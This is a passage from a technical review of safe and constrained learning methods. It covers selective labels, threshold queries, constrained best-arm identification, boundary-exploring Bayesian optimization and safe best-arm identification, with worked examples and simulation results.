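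De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard statistical corrections for a biased sample often fail here, even when the data include every relevant feature. One common correction gives more weight to accepted cases that resemble refused ones, but there are no such cases if the filter refused every case of that kind. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using cases on which experts have decided consistently, though the model could then learn any mistakes the experts share.

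### Recovering the missing labels

The learner can get some of the labels back by deliberately querying candidates just below the threshold. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh's version for a lender works like this:

1. The lender accepts everyone above the threshold.
2. It estimates a reference score for bad borrowers, such as their median score. It then sets a lower limit so that, by its current estimate, half of the bad borrowers between the limit and the threshold score below the reference.
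3. It accepts a random share of the applicants between the limit and the threshold.
4. It moves the reference to the actual median of the bad borrowers it observed in that range, then recalculates the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 620, the reference is 560 and the lower limit is 500. If 70 of 100 bad borrowers who score between 500 and 620 are above 560, the reference was too low and the lender raises it. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh prove that the estimates converge to the true values if each group's scores have a single peak and the lender has to learn only one number about each group. A second cluster of good borrowers far below the limit would violate the single-peak condition, and the lender would never find that cluster.

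This remedy is unacceptable if a violation could kill someone. The learner can then query only the safe side of the edge, as SafeOpt does.

Random audits draw from all the refused candidates, including those far below the threshold, but most audits cause violations when most refusals are correct. In the example with 30 acceptable candidates, the filter refused 6 acceptable and 63 unacceptable ones, so ten random audits would cause about nine violations and have a 38% chance of finding no false refusals. With 95 acceptable candidates, about four audits in five would find a false refusal. Audits therefore cause the fewest violations where the filter is least useful, and like queries near the threshold, they are an option only when violations are tolerable.

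A smaller test can reduce the harm. For example, a bank can offer a micro-loan to someone who wouldn't qualify for a large loan. The result is less reliable, because someone who repays a small loan might still default on a large one. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh show that full loans correct the lender's estimates faster but, under certain conditions, cost more. A small test doesn't solve the problem if it doesn't predict the result of the full one, or if it could still do serious harm.

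More labels also don't help much if the filter's input lacks the detail that separates safe cases from unsafe ones, as happened with the maze robot's images.

### Which test to run first

Drug developers can often test toxicity separately from potency. Cai and Kandasamy (2025) show in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* that checking the constraints first, and measuring performance only for the candidates that pass, can take several times as many tests as necessary.

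Their learner has a fixed list of options and can repeatedly run noisy tests of an option's performance or of any one constraint. To tell which side of a limit an option is on, it needs a number of tests that grows as 1/gap², where the gap is the option's distance from the limit. A gap of 0.25 therefore takes 16 units of testing, and a gap of 0.1 takes 100.

The learner can reject an option if it either violates a constraint or performs worse than an option already known to be acceptable. In each round, Cai and Kandasamy's method picks the two options that look most promising and tests their performance. If it is still unclear whether an option is acceptable, the method also tests the constraint that the option seems most likely to violate.

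They compared this adaptive method with two fixed orders in simulations with five options and three constraints. The table shows how many tests each fixed order needed relative to the adaptive method, averaged over ten runs.

| Problem | Constraints first | Performance first |
|---|---|---|
| The four best performers are all unacceptable | 0.58 | 3.09 |
| All five options are acceptable | 3.13 | 0.84 |
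| Several kinds of poor option | 4.00 | 3.47 |

Checking constraints first was the best approach when the options that looked best were unacceptable. It did badly when all five options were acceptable, because it certified every one of them. Each option was only 0.1 inside each of its three limits, so certifying it took about 300 units of testing. The adaptive method could reject the four poorer performers using 1 to 16 units each, so it needed to certify only the best one.

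Cai and Kandasamy also prove a lower bound on the number of tests and show that their method comes close to it when the permitted error probability is very small. They treat every test as equally expensive. If a toxicity test cost a tenth as much as a potency test, checking constraints first would make sense more often.

They also ran a simulation using figures from an arthritis drug trial. The most effective dose, 300 mg, worked for 53.7% of patients, but 61% had an adverse event, above the 50% limit. The only acceptable dose was 150 mg, which worked for 46.5%. The adaptive method again needed the fewest tests.

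### Why the best candidate is often at the edge

An engineer who wants a light aircraft wing removes material until the wing is about to break, so the best design is right next to the ones that fail. More generally, the best candidate must be either at a peak, where every small change makes it worse, or up against a constraint. Otherwise, a small change could improve it without violating a constraint.

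Tian, Zuniga and colleagues (2024), in *Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints*, checked nine engineering problems, including a gearbox, a pressure vessel and a gas pipeline, and found that the best known design for each was at the limit of at least one constraint. The problems came from a collection of mechanical designs, so the result may not hold for constraints such as a person's comfort. Tian and colleagues also note that the optimum can be well inside the acceptable region when people choose the constraints.

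False refusals are a bigger problem than the base-rate example suggests if the best candidates lie near the edge of the acceptable region. A classifier is usually least certain there, so a strict filter is especially likely to refuse them.

Tian and colleagues' method, BE-CBO, deliberately searches on both sides of the predicted edge. Five neural networks estimate the probability P(x) that a candidate is acceptable, and the spread of their predictions gives an uncertainty σ(x). The learner then maximises expected improvement among candidates for which

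P(x) ≥ 0.5 − σ(x)

Suppose the lightest wing that holds has a P of 0.45. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would reject it. BE-CBO would accept it if σ were 0.1, which would lower the threshold to 0.4, but not if σ were 0.02. Greater uncertainty makes BE-CBO accept more candidates and SafeOpt accept fewer.

### Results of searching the edge

Tian and colleagues tested BE-CBO on the nine engineering problems and three artificial functions, with 200 queries per run and ten runs of each method. Queries that violated a constraint returned no value for the objective. BE-CBO performed well on all 12 problems, while the other methods' results varied from problem to problem. It narrowly lost to SCBO on the largest problem, a beam with 30 settings. SCBO searches within small regions that it moves and resizes, which helps when there are many settings. SCBO was designed for constraints that return numbers,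 so Tian and colleagues had to adapt it to yes/no results.

Letting riskier candidates through the filter did not always lead to more violations. On three of the engineering problems, BE-CBO found more acceptable designs than any other method, while most of the other methods' queries were violations. Learning the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable designs evidently helped BE-CBO avoid later failures.

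Some of the advantage came from the neural networks. When the team replaced them with a GP classifier, performance fell significantly on half the problems. To test the filter rule alone, they kept the networks and tried two other rules:

- Weighting expected improvement by P did clearly worse. If the model greatly overestimated the value of a candidate that would almost certainly fail, the learner could choose it anyway. The failure barely changed the classifier, which had already predicted it, so the learner went on to choose similar candidates.
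- A fixed threshold of 0.5 did about as well as BE-CBO on problems with few settings. It explored much more slowly on the 30-setting beam, and it made no progress at all on the hardest artificial functions, where acceptable candidates were rare.

BE-CBO also did well on three functions whose optimum the team had moved inside the acceptable region. The rule lets the learner search near that region's edge but doesn't force it to. However, the rule doesn't account for the damage a violation can do, such as burning out a motor.

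Later work has not settled how BE-CBO compares with newer methods. Ascia and colleagues tested their method against SCBO, weighted expected improvement and three others, but not BE-CBO. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) reports that its method reached its highest share of acceptable queries within 5 to 10 batches on problems with 60 and 200 settings, and that SCBO took about twice as many batches to reach a comparable share. However, a learner could achieve a high share by staying far from the edge of the acceptable region, without finding better designs.

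### How many queries a safe choice takes

*Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) analyses how many queries it takes to find the best safe option. Each option has a list of features z, a value zᵀθ and a risk zᵀμ, where θ and μ are unknown weights. An option is safe if its risk is at most γ. Each query returns noisy measurements of an option's value and risk. Because all options share the same weights, querying one option also gives information about the others.

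Two gaps determine how hard the problem is. The safety gap, S(z) = γ − zᵀμ, is positive for a safe option and negative for an unsafe one. The value gap, V(z), is how much less valuable an option is than the best safe one, or zero if it is more valuable. The following invented example uses three options like those in the paper. It assumes that costs are 1/gap² and that learning about one option reveals nothing about the others.

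| Option | Safety gap | Value gap | Cost to settle its safety | Cost to show it is worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the best safe option | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | – |
| B, nearly as valuable but very unsafe | −0.5 | 0.05 | 4 | 400 |
| C, slightly unsafe and much less valuable | −0.05 | 0.5 | 400 | 4 |

An efficient learner certifies A, rejects B as unsafe and rejects C as inferior, at a total cost of 12. A learner that first settled the safety of every option would incur a cost of 408, almost all of it on C. If A's safety gap were only 0.05, certifying A would cost 400, which would be unavoidable because the winner has to be safe. This case may be common, since the best option is often near the safety boundary.

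Camilleri and colleagues' algorithm, BESIDE, gradually refines its estimates of both gaps and stops investigating an option's safety once it is clearly inferior. With one constraint, the number of queries grows roughly as the sum of two terms:

safety term: min over λ of max over z of u(z) / (|S(z)| + V(z))²

value term: min over λ of max over z ≠ z* of u(z − z*) / (B(z) + V(z))²

Here λ is a plan for dividing the queries among the options, and z* is the best safe option. B(z) is how far z exceeds the limit, or zero if z is safe. The function u measures how much uncertainty the plan leaves about an option's risk, or about the difference in value between two options. This form leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and it assumes that requiring a slightly larger safety margin lowers the achievable value by only a similarly small amount.

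The learner needs to plan for both value comparisons and safety. On one problem, Camilleri and colleagues prove that planning only for value comparisons takes at least on the order of 1/ε³ queries, compared with 1/ε² for BESIDE, where ε is the permitted error. On another, planning only for safety takes on the order of 1/ε^1.5 queries, compared with 1/ε for BESIDE. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, at an error of 0.01 these plans would need 100 times and 10 times as many queries as BESIDE, respectively.

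In simulations, BESIDE was compared with a method that first determined which options were safe and then looked for the best among them. In one test, all the options were safe, but the best was hard to certify as safe and the second best was easy. With 100 options, BESIDE needed about half as many queries as the other method.

The team also tested a simplified version, without the proof, that learned to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The constraint limited the share of its positive predictions that were wrong. This version needed about half as many labels as random sampling to reach a given limit, and it did similarly well on a credit data set. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint, since active learning often beats random sampling even without a constraint.

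### When every query must be safe

BESIDE can query unsafe options while it learns. Only its final choice has to be safe, and that choice may exceed the limit by up to ε. Zhang, Fiez and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation*, describe BESIDE as keeping exploration safe, but Camilleri and colleagues explicitly leave that problem open. Cai and Kandasamy's method and BE-CBO also allow unacceptable queries. The method in *Cost Aware Best Arm Identification* (2024) discourages costly actions without forbidding them.

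*Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) forbids unsafe queries, as SafeOpt and StageOpt do. The learner can try an option at reduced strength, such as a lower dose of a drug or a lower power setting on a phone mast. It first tests every option at a level known to be safe. From the results, it calculates a cautious maximum level for each option, then looks for the best option without exceeding those levels.

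They compared this method with the same kind of learner without safety limits on an artificial problem with four options, averaging over ten runs.

| Method | Queries before stopping | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety limits | 1,914.7 | 93.5% |
| With safety limits | 4,254.2 | 0% |

Restricting the search to safe queries made it about 2.2 times as long. The most informative option was safe only up to half strength, where the signal is half as large but the noise is the same. Each query at half strength gives a quarter as much information, so the learner needs about four times as many queries of that option for the same precision. The problem was designed to make this option important, so the increase could be much smaller on other problems.

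Cautious limits can also reduce the value of the final choice. If an option is safe up to half strength but the learner can certify it only up to 45%, the learner loses a tenth of the value it could safely have had. Shang and colleagues show that a longer initial phase reduces this loss, and that updating the limits during the search helps in practice. This approach requires options that have a weaker version to start with.
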